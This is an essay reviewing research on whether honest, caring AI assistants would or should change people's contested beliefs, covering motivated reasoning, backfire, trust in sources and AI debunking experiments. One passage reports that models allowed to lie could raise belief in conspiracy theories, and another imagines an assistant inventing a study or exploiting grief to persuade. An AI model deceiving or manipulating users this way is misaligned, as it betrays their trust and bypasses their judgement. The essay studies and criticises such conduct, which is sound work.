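# Would an aligned, emotionally intelligent AI assistant change people's minds on contested beliefs, and should it?

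## What the question asks

AI assistants are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. People use them for help with everything from tax forms to marital quarrels, and some of those conversations touch on contested beliefs, meaning beliefs on which sizeable groups disagree, such as that vaccines cause autism or that God exists. An assistant with good intentions and sensitivity to people's feelings might change many minds on such matters, or almost none. People also disagree about whether it should try.

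In 2025, two people who think about AI safety argued in writing over the prediction. The pessimist had described a distant future in which AI systems do roughly what humans want, nobody has seized power, and most people can afford an assistant. Even in that future, the pessimist expected many religious believers to hold on to claims that the evidence contradicts, such as an Earth less than ten thousand years old, because AI would make those claims easier to protect. The optimist doubted this, and thought it would be surprising if anyone could still confine people to assistants that state blatant falsehoods when they can freely choose one that cares strongly about their welfare.

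The pessimist replied with a choice between two chatbots, one that people know will lead them out of their religion and one that they know won't. Most people will probably choose the second, and someone will be willing to sell it to them.

The optimist predicted in reply that no company would sell a chatbot that stops its owner from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would at some point talk to an honest one, out of curiosity or by accident. If that chatbot thought the person was in a bad situation, it would eventually deconvert them, perhaps by first convincing them just to stay in touch until they could talk everything through. The optimist was not very confident in this forecast, and said it depended on how far laws or similar safeguards would let someone go in keeping another person away from other chatbots.

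The pessimist saw no structural difference between an honest chatbot that wants to change your religion and a dishonest one that wants to take all your money. People will reasonably want their own AI to watch over the conversations they and their children have with any other chatbot. This reply is better than it may look, because someone deciding which chatbots to allow can rely only on their present beliefs, including the ones in dispute.

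### Five steps, and a separate question

For the optimist to be right, five things have to happen in order:

1. The person talks to an honest, caring assistant.
2. The assistant raises the disagreement, or engages with it when the person does.
3. The person's belief moves.
4. The belief moves toward the truth.
5. The change lasts.

The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of success (an invented figure) once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. The optimist can partly answer this by saying that minds will change "eventually", since people will talk to assistants for decades. Ten independent attempts at 17 per cent each would give about an 84 per cent chance of at least one success. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. A person who picked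 an assistant because it doesn't challenge their religion will probably still have that assistant next year, for the same reason.

Most experiments don't show whether a person would ever encounter the assistant, because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Simon (2026), who studies the societal effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this matters a good deal. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention at all. The pessimist's two chatbots raise a related problem, except that the believers in that example know what is on offer and decline it.

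Experimenters usually take care of the second step as well, by instructing the model to argue. Outside the laboratory, the model may get no such instruction. An assistant helping with a sermon or a school timetable may have no reason to bring up the age of the Earth, and a caring one might judge that a user's false belief about it does them no harm. The optimist's forecast covers only people whom the chatbot judges to be badly off, so an assistant could fulfil it completely and still leave many false beliefs unchanged.

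There is much firmer evidence that beliefs shift once the conversation is under way. Simon describes a study by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and elsewhere, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes shifted by an average of around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a control group. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports smaller shifts in a harder setting, elections. Chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points toward Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The models in those election experiments, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, are now old, so the figures may well understate what current systems can do.

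A chatbot can change someone's mind without moving them closer to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that their American participants were unsure about. The models were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. An honest assistant would not be allowed to lie, which is one reason to expect better from it. Still, we can't tell whether someone ended up better informed just from knowing that a chatbot shifted their view by 10 points.

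Vanguard reports follow-up figures from David Rand, a Cornell professor and a senior author of the election research. About half the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. Rand notes that effects lasting a month are comparatively rare in social science, but the optimist has a much longer period in mind.

All five steps together may not settle whether an assistant should try to change someone's mind. If an assistant permanently brought someone to a true belief by inventing a study, or by choosing the week after a funeral to press its case, most people would think it had wronged that person. An assistant might also be right to say plainly that vaccines do not cause autism, even to someone who will never accept it. Measuring how many people changed their minds therefore cannot settle what the assistant owed them. Predictions still matter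 to the ethics, because the case for speaking up is weaker if doing so reliably drives people to a worse adviser.

### The terms

An aligned AI assistant is one that reliably acts on good intentions toward its user, is honest, and has no hidden aim of its own or of a third party. This requires more than obedience, and the two sides of the 2025 exchange seem to have had different things in mind. The pessimist imagined AI systems that broadly do what humans want, which could include one that shields a user from unwelcome evidence because the user ordered it to. The optimist imagined an assistant that cares about the user's welfare and won't state egregious falsehoods. Distinguishing the two meanings resolves some of their disagreement. An assistant aligned in the fuller sense could avoid the subject of religion at a user's request, but it could not tell the user, even on request, that geologists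 have found the Earth to be six thousand years old, because that would be a lie.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognize what a person feels and needs, and to respond appropriately. People can easily confuse it with a warm tone or a habit of agreeing. A doctor shows it when she notices that a parent's question about vaccines comes from fear for their child, and addresses that fear before discussing statistics. She can do this in a fairly dry voice and without conceding anything about the vaccine.

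A con artist could use the same skill, so we need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion means trying to change what someone believes by giving them reasons or experiences they can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Simon makes a similar distinction and remarks that people often conflate the two. Suppose an assistant knows that a user trusts her sister, a nurse. It might suggest asking the sister how she decided about her own children, and the user can do that and remain unconvinced. If it makes up a quotation from the sister, it has manipulated the user, even if the quotation is medically correct. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as an assistant that offers only true facts but selects them to favour one conclusion.

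Epistemic respect, or respect in matters of knowledge and belief, means treating people as entitled and able to form their own beliefs. Manipulation violates it more or less by definition. It is less obvious whether honest persuasion does when nobody asked for it. Arguing uninvited with a stranger about God can seem disrespectful, but so can deciding on the stranger's behalf that they couldn't bear the argument.

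### Three kinds of contested belief

Some contested beliefs are factual claims with a well-supported answer. For example, many people believe that vaccines cause autism, despite strong evidence against it. Others are factual claims that remain unsettled. Informed people who have read the same studies still disagree, for example, about whether smartphones are a main cause of worsening mental health among teenagers. Still others are moral or religious claims with no agreed test, such as the claim that God exists.

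To judge whether a conversation left someone with a truer belief, an observer needs an answer that does not depend on the conversation or on the observer's own sympathies. For example, confidence in the claim that vaccines cause autism should be close to zero, so each point by which a believer's confidence drops makes the belief more accurate.

With smartphones the same drop is ambiguous. A person who goes from 80 to 64 per cent sure may have moved closer to what the evidence warrants, or away from a claim that later research will confirm. Researchers can check whether the chatbot's individual statements were accurate and whether the person now knows of studies on both sides, but they can't yet tell whether the conclusion is right. For the existence of God, they can't expect to find out later either. An atheist and a believer would disagree about whether the same 16-point fall was an improvement,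 and there is no third party whose judgment both would accept.

A claim that is open at first can be settled as evidence comes in. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* covers experiments on conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Researchers ran the experiments while the events were fresh and even the investigators knew little. Some of what participants believed was false on the available evidence, and some of it was still open. The researchers set up the chatbot, called DebunkBot, to acknowledge when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, which seems the right policy for claims that are not yet settled.

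Worldviews also combine these kinds of belief. The pessimist's example was a Christian community that teaches a young Earth. The age of the Earth has a well-supported answer, while there is no agreed test for the existence of God, and many Christians believe in God and accept the geologists' figure. An assistant could therefore correct someone's belief about the Earth's age without changing their faith. The word "deconversion" obscures this distinction. Evidence that chatbots can correct a false factual belief doesn't show that they can talk someone out of a religion, or that doing so would be an improvement. Preferring one candidate to another is also partly a matter of values, so a four-point shift in the election studies shows that people changed their preferences, but not whether any of them moved toward something true.

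### How experiments measure a change of belief

The usual method is to ask people how confident they are in a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. In the experiments that New Atlas covers, researchers studied 1,514 American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the two shootings. Each participant explained what they thought had happened and why they thought so, then rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group discussed their own theories with DebunkBot for at least five rounds. Another received a sheet of 15 facts about the event, with citations. The control group talked to the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

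The pets have a serious purpose. People's ratings drift between one asking and the next, whatever happens in between. Someone who gave an unusually high number the first time will tend to give a more ordinary one later, and some participants guess what the researcher hopes to see. Because chance alone decides who lands in which group, the drift should be about the same in each, and researchers can subtract it:

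effect = (change in the group that discussed the belief) − (change in the control group)

The fact sheet answers a different question, namely whether the conversation adds anything to the information in it.

A believer who starts at 80 and ends at 64 has fallen by 16 points, or 20 per cent of the starting score, and news reports may use either figure. The percentage depends on the starting point. A person who goes from 20 to 4 has also fallen by 16 points, but by 80 per cent. If comparable people in the control group drifted from 80 to 78 over the same period, the conversation accounts for 14 of the first believer's 16 points. At 64, that believer still accepts the claim but is less sure of it. This may affect what they do next, but they would probably give the same answer as before to a yes-or-no question.

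Averages need the same care, because one average can describe very different results. An average fall of 16 points could mean that everyone dropped from 80 to 64, in which case nobody has stopped believing, or that four people in five stayed at 80 and the fifth went to zero. The difference matters for the optimist's forecast because deconversion is a large change in one person, not a small doubt spread over many. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes than arguing for it did, which the average alone would not have shown.

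The ratings are also self-reported. In the election studies, roughly one respondent in 10 in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched the candidate they said they would vote for, but Rand notes that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring what people do. Simon cites a recent preprint in which chatbots outdid experienced campaigners at getting people to donate money. A donation is harder to fake than a number on a slider, though it need not reflect any change of belief.

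To learn whether a change lasts, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again later. If the believer who fell from 80 to 64 kept half of that change after a month, as in the British follow-up, they would be back at 72. If they kept a third, as in the American one, they would be at about 75.

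## Experiments on how people respond to correction

Researchers were correcting people's beliefs in experiments for decades before chatbots could do it. People judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, as the early work suggested. But later experiments have given little support to two other conclusions that many people drew from that work: that clever people are the most prone to this bias, and that corrections usually make people more stubborn.

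### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one the evidence best supports. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the standard account of how this works, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true still feels obliged to justify it in a way that would convince a neutral observer. They therefore search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and draw the conclusion if they find enough. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures.

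Kunda describes an experiment in which people read an article about caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion, such as heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine promotes the disease, were less persuaded. They listed fewer strengths in the research and rated every part of its method as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones. Kunda argues that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often have to accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong.

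### The death penalty experiment

The best-known experiment on this subject is about capital punishment. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, proposed that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw a summary of each result first, then a fuller account with criticisms of the method, and rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8.

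Students who supported the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 for how well it was conducted, and gave the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. Edwards (1996) calls this the prior belief effect. After reading everything, supporters estimated that their own views had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents estimated that theirs had moved 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two groups' views further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

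The result about ratings has held up well, but the one about polarization has not. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report how much their own attitudes had changed, which people judge poorly. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared attitudes before and after reading has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, however, concluded that real moves from a moderate position to a more extreme one do happen, but infrequently.

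A more basic problem is that all 48 students read both studies, so there was no control group. To address this, Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online in 2014, as one part of a larger experiment, and got nearly the same results as in 1979. Supporters rated the study they liked 3.2 points higher for quality than the one they disliked, and opponents preferred theirs by 2.8 points. But they also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. More evidence for deterrence strengthened people's belief in it and more evidence against it weakened that belief, whichever side they had started on. Among conservatives, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

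People can therefore call a study weak and still move toward its conclusion. Similarly, a user who dismisses an assistant's evidence may still be swayed a little by it, and someone who read only the transcript would miss the change.

### The backfire effect

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles that contained a misleading claim, and added a correction for some of the readers. One correction said that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who read it became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. This is the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. If it were common, an honest assistant could do harm just by raising a subject.

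The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, does not seem to be common. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants. They chose polarized political claims where they would expect backfire, and none of the corrections produced it.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash too, in three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In the minimum wage experiment, which gave the clearest results, participants watched videos for or against raising the wage and named the hourly wage they thought right. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and starting positions, Guess and Coppock found that favourable videos raised the Democrats' figure by about $1.51 and the Republicans' by about $0.80. Unfavourable videos lowered the figures by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively.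 The Republican estimates are rough because there were only 226 Republicans, but both parties moved in the direction of the argument. Across the three experiments, no party or ideological group showed backlash. People who cared little about gun control showed an apparent backlash, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

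In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), Alexander Coppock argues that people on opposite sides of an issue tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they see the same information. This helps explain why political argument feels useless. If one person starts 80 per cent sure of a claim and another 20 per cent sure, and the same evidence takes 10 points off each, they are still 60 points apart.

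These results are averages over groups, so they don't rule out that a few people believe a false claim more strongly after someone corrects them. But the fear that correction would have this effect on most users is not a good reason to design an assistant that stays silent about false beliefs.

### Whether better reasoners resist better

The pessimist might retreat to a subtler worry, that people with the skill to evaluate evidence use it to protect the beliefs of their own group. If so, an assistant that helped people reason better would only entrench them. The main evidence is an experiment on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Kahan (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, worked with three colleagues and gave American adults a small table of results to interpret. A similar problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans’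 understanding of policy data* has these invented figures:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (84 per cent), so the figures favour gun control. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime, but the table includes more cities with gun control than without it.

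Some of Kahan's participants saw a table like this about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people, so the right answer was sometimes "better" and sometimes "worse". Overall, 59 per cent of participants got it wrong. When the table was about skin cream, people who scored higher on numeracy did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's party. Among highly numerate partisans, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it undermined. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

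In Kahan's explanation, skilled people accept the quick answer when they like it and do the arithmetic only when they don't. He adds that this can be sensible for the individual. One citizen's belief about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but a belief that offends their friends could do them serious harm. A member of a community that teaches the Earth is young is in the same position, or a worse one, because they may lose their family if they change their mind.

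But the finding about numeracy has replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023) counted one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that failed to, and three that got mixed results. Among the failures, Ballarini and Sloman (*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general, but it was no stronger in numerate people. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022) used tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and similar topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in a sample of 1,114.

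Kahan and one of his co-authors objected that early failures to replicate their result used small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after checking with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and added four more political topics. Numerate people were better at reading the table, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. Politics had a separate effect, as people were 9 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side. I put much more weight on this study than on the original, so the worry that better reasoning entrenches people now looks weak.

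### Distrust of the source

People may reject good evidence because they doubt whoever is supplying it. The discussion so far has assumed that they are defending a belief they want to keep. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise from its bias. A used-car salesman may know exactly what a car is worth and still quote too high a figure because he profits from the sale, so a buyer who ignores him isn't reasoning badly.

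Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect of trust can be. Suppose a health agency announces that vaccines do not cause autism. For someone who hears this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the announcement if vaccines do cause autism) ÷ (chance of the announcement if they don't)

Anna and Ben are both 80 per cent sure that vaccines cause autism, or odds of 4 to 1. They then hear the agency deny a link. Anna trusts the agency. She thinks it would be 90 per cent likely to deny a link if there were none, and only 10 per cent likely to deny a real one. Her odds become 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44 to 1, and her confidence falls to 31 per cent. Ben agrees with the 90 per cent figure, but he thinks the agency wants to protect its vaccination programme and would deny a real link 80 per cent of the time. His odds become 4 × 0.8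 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.6 to 1, and he is still 78 per cent sure. The same announcement should therefore move Anna by 49 points and Ben by 2.

Even backfire can be rational on these terms. If Clara also starts at 80 per cent, but thinks the agency would issue a denial 90 per cent of the time when it had something to hide and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, she should be 86 per cent sure after a denial.

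Ben and Clara are still wrong about vaccines. The formula shows only that their response to the announcement was consistent with their opinion of the agency, and they may have formed that opinion badly. They may even distrust the agency because they dislike what it says, in which case motivated reasoning has biased their trust in it. But if distrust is the obstacle, an assistant would do better to show Ben evidence he can check than to repeat the agency's conclusion more kindly.

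Most people are unsure how far to trust a source, so a single announcement can change their opinion of both the claim and the source. Suppose a believer thinks it equally likely that the agency is reliable, in Anna's sense, or that it would issue a denial 90 per cent of the time whatever the truth. After the announcement, the believer's confidence in the link should fall from 80 to 69 per cent, and their confidence that the agency is reliable should fall from 50 to 22 per cent. A doubter who starts at 20 per cent, with the same view of the agency, should end at 12 per cent and think it 45 per cent likely to be reliable. Both have moved toward the evidence, and the believer now trusts the source much less than the doubter does, even though neither wanted a particular answer to be true. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern with the death penalty.

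Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that the polarization reported in 1979 is consistent with people evaluating the evidence without bias.

Many classic experiments can't separate these explanations. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) describes the usual design. Researchers give people two pieces of information that are as alike as possible, except that one suits their politics and the other challenges it. The researchers can randomly assign the information but not people's politics. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs and trust different sources. Any of these differences could explain why they judge the same study differently.

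In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise this objection to the numeracy experiment. They suggest that numerate people may rely more heavily on what they already believe about gun control, and that party loyalty may play no part. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s also used prior beliefs to explain most of the evidence for motivated reasoning. She accepted that many individual studies were open to this objection, but noted that the few researchers who had tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results.

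Stagnaro and colleagues asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic. Even after the researchers accounted for those beliefs, people were 8 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Distrust doesn't obviously explain this either, because people were asked only what the figures showed, which someone can answer correctly while thinking the figures are fake. This is fairly good evidence that some motivated reasoning exists, but it isn't conclusive, because a short survey won't capture everything a person believed beforehand.

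A cleaner test would vary people's motives while giving them the same information. Kunda reviews experiments that come close, in which some participants expected to have to justify their judgements to others. If they knew this before they saw the information, they relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. But they had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so it is unclear whether the same instruction would help people defending their religion or political party.

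Trust matters especially when the correction comes from a machine. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which 1,372 people saw a piece of misinformation about gun control, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. People differed widely in how accurate they assumed the system was, and those whose prior beliefs fitted the misinformation were more likely to keep believing it. In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the system was 67 per cent accurate, close to what people expect of existing AI systems, and others that it was 97 per cent accurate. Prior beliefs had less influence on those told the higher figure.

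Bayes' rule predicts this. A believer might be 80 per cent sure of the false claim and a doubter 20 per cent sure. If the checker is equally accurate on true and false claims, a correction from one that is right 67 per cent of the time should lower their confidence to 66 and 11 per cent, still 55 points apart. A correction from one that is right 97 per cent of the time should lower it to 11 and 1 per cent. So some apparent stubbornness toward AI corrections may be a reasonable response to a tool that people think is often wrong. In the experiment, though, participants' only evidence of the system's accuracy was what the researchers told them. Ben would distrust an assistant's claim about its own accuracy, just as he distrusts the health agency.

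### What corrections change, and for how long

A correction that changes someone's belief may still not last. Coppock and colleagues ran eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants in total. They showed people political misinformation and fact-checks of it, and later asked them again what they believed. They reported in the *British Journal of Political Science* that 66 per cent of the fact-checks' initial effect remained after one week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks.

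Both figures were too high. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a 2026 correction notice, reports that they came from an earlier draft of the analysis and that a copying error in the code had hidden the problem. The corrected figures are 48.9 per cent for one week and 34.3 per cent for more than two weeks. The margin of error for the second figure runs from slightly below zero to 76 per cent, so the data can't show that any effect was left on average. The researchers followed six issues for more than two weeks. The correction had barely faded on one of them, whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, but there was no detectable effect on the other five.

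The chatbot effects that Rand described lasted longer, with a third to a half remaining after a month. The comparison is loose because the topics and measures were different, but it gives some reason to think that conversations have longer-lasting effects than fact-checks. An assistant in daily use could also repeat a correction whenever the subject came up, which a newspaper's fact-checker can't do for a particular reader.

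Even while their effects last, corrections also change people's feelings much less than their beliefs. Coppock and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt toward the politicians and institutions that the claims were about. The published effect of a fact-check on those feelings was under a quarter of a point. The *Errata* raise it to 0.80 of a point, because the original code had included people who never saw the claim in question. Even at the higher figure, the fact-checks changed beliefs about 13 times as much as they changed feelings.

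In the death penalty experiment, people's factual beliefs also changed more than their policy views. Guess and Coppock found that each study supporting deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 of a point on the seven-point scale, but raised their support for the death penalty by only 0.01. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by 0.50 and their support for the death penalty by 0.26.

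This can be reasonable. A woman who supports the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve it can accept that it deters nobody and still support it. Attitudes can change when someone addresses the reasons behind them, as the election chatbots did when they argued for a candidate. But correcting a fact often doesn't change the worldview around it.

### What a fixed message cannot test

In these experiments, everyone in a group got the same article, video or table, usually once. Participants could not reply and have their own objections answered. The students in the 1979 experiment read criticisms of each study, but the researchers had chosen those criticisms in advance. As with the paid chatbot studies, the results don't show who would have avoided the information if they could.

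A long conversation tailored to one person could work better or worse than a fixed message. On Kunda's account, people hold on to a belief they want as long as they can find a plausible justification for it. An assistant could answer each justification as it came up, until the person ran out or showed that they could keep producing new ones indefinitely. Ben's case is different because good answers will do little for him while he suspects whoever is giving them. A patient exchange might let him test the assistant on things he already knows, or trace its evidence to a source he trusts, but it might also convince him that the assistant is working for the agency. Researchers can find out which of these happens by using debunking dialogues, in which they instruct an AI system to argue a person out of a false belief.

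## Experiments in which an AI argues against a false belief

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether dialogue can correct false beliefs. Someone who thinks the government is hiding evidence of UFOs can dismiss any official denial as part of the cover-up, and has often read far more about the subject than the friend arguing with them. According to several popular theories in psychology, evidence hardly matters to such people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a correction that addresses one person's reasons may not address another's.

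### The 2024 experiments

In the first of two experiments, an online sample of Americans described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, summarised each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people whose theory really was a conspiracy theory and whose rating was at least 50.

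They randomly assigned about 60 per cent of participants to a debunking dialogue. The model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. The three rounds of messages took a little over eight minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The other 40 per cent also had three rounds with the model, but about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

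The second experiment was larger. The researchers no longer asked participants to rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, because the list might have influenced their choice. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting in answers written by another chatbot.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. The debunking group's belief fell by about 21 per cent of its starting score, compared with 1 per cent for the control group. In the second experiment, the difference between the groups was 12.3 points, with falls of 19 and 3 per cent. These figures imply that the average believer in the first experiment's debunking group started at roughly 82 and ended at roughly 65, which is still on the believing side of the scale.

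Some people changed their minds much more than the average. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of people were below the midpoint of the belief scale after the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4 per cent of the controls. Nearly three in four still leaned toward the theory, and some of those who had crossed the midpoint were probably just unsure. But an extra quarter of believers stopped leaning toward a conspiracy theory, which is a lot for an eight-minute conversation. One participant wrote that it was the "very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

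The change also lasted. When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their ratings had not changed significantly since just after the conversation. About 14 per cent of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. The effect lasted much better than that of the political fact-checks, which had shrunk by about two thirds after two weeks, and better than that of the election chatbots. Nobody has shown why. People may remember an answer to their own argument better than an answer to someone else's, but the topics were also different, and people keep hearing new reasons to change their minds back during an election campaign.

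Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had mostly achieved little. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis, pooled 273 results from almost 28,000 people, and the average effect was 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are). Costello and colleagues' two experiments produced effects of 1.15 and 0.79. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage, because the researchers kept only people in the upper half of the scale, whose scores were close together, so each point counted for more. The first experiment's figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it had been 26, the same 16.8-point fall would have been an effect of 0.65, still four times the earlier average. In Undark's *Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (2024), Gianluca Demartini, a data scientist who had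 no part in the research, called the chatbot the strongest intervention so far.

The model also seems to have used accurate claims to move people toward the truth. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of its claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1 per cent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model didn't reduce their belief in it, though there were too few of these participants for a precise estimate.

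### The correction

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that the editors are looking into a possible problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article's account of which participants the researchers had screened out didn't match their published code, and an error in merging code had put stray rows into the public dataset. As a result, other people had trouble reproducing some of the exact figures. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

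In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The journal was still checking at the time, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. The same article reports more independent support from Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist whose early work warned about backfire. He said that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. Those experiments don't depend on the faulty dataset, so they are more reassuring than any reanalysis of it.

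On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* (2024). The original article reported 2,190 participants. The corrected samples are 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094, of whom 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still gives an average fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months, but it gives no new estimates in points. As of early October 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction. The more exact figures here are therefore the original ones, and some may change a little.

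A rough calculation suggests that they won't change much. The first experiment's sample shrank from 774 to 748. Even if all 26 missing people had been in the debunking group and had gone from 100 to 0, which is extremely unlikely, the effect without them would still have been about 12 points. The calculation isn't conclusive, because 26 is a net figure, and the researchers may have removed more people than that and added others.

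### People with more at stake

The optimist's forecast is about people whose false belief is a large part of their lives. The researchers asked participants how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, and the chatbot had less effect on those who rated it more important. Among people who gave the highest rating, belief fell by 5.8 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. Costello and colleagues emphasize that belief fell even in this group, but the drop was a third of the average effect in the first experiment and could have been close to nothing.

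Other signs of commitment made less difference. People in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who accepted almost all of the 15 well-known theories, still lowered their belief by about 9 points. Belief in fraud at the 2020 US presidential election fell by about 11 points and belief in COVID-19 conspiracies by about 12, even though both are tied to politics. Belief fell further among people with more trust in AI or public institutions, but the researchers estimate that it typically fell by about 10 points even among those with minimal trust in AI.

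Arguing against one conspiracy theory also weakened belief in others. Belief in the other well-known theories that participants had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of about 5 points remained two months later. People in the debunking group also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The study did not check whether they acted on these intentions.

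In a preregistered trial, 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or joined one of two control groups. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief in the theory, even though beliefs about a hated group might be harder to shift than others, because giving them up can mean giving up a grievance or an identity. Participants who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews also became more favourable toward them. In fact-checking experiments, by contrast, corrections barely changed how people felt about the politicians involved. The conspiracy theory may have been one reason these participants viewed Jews unfavourably.

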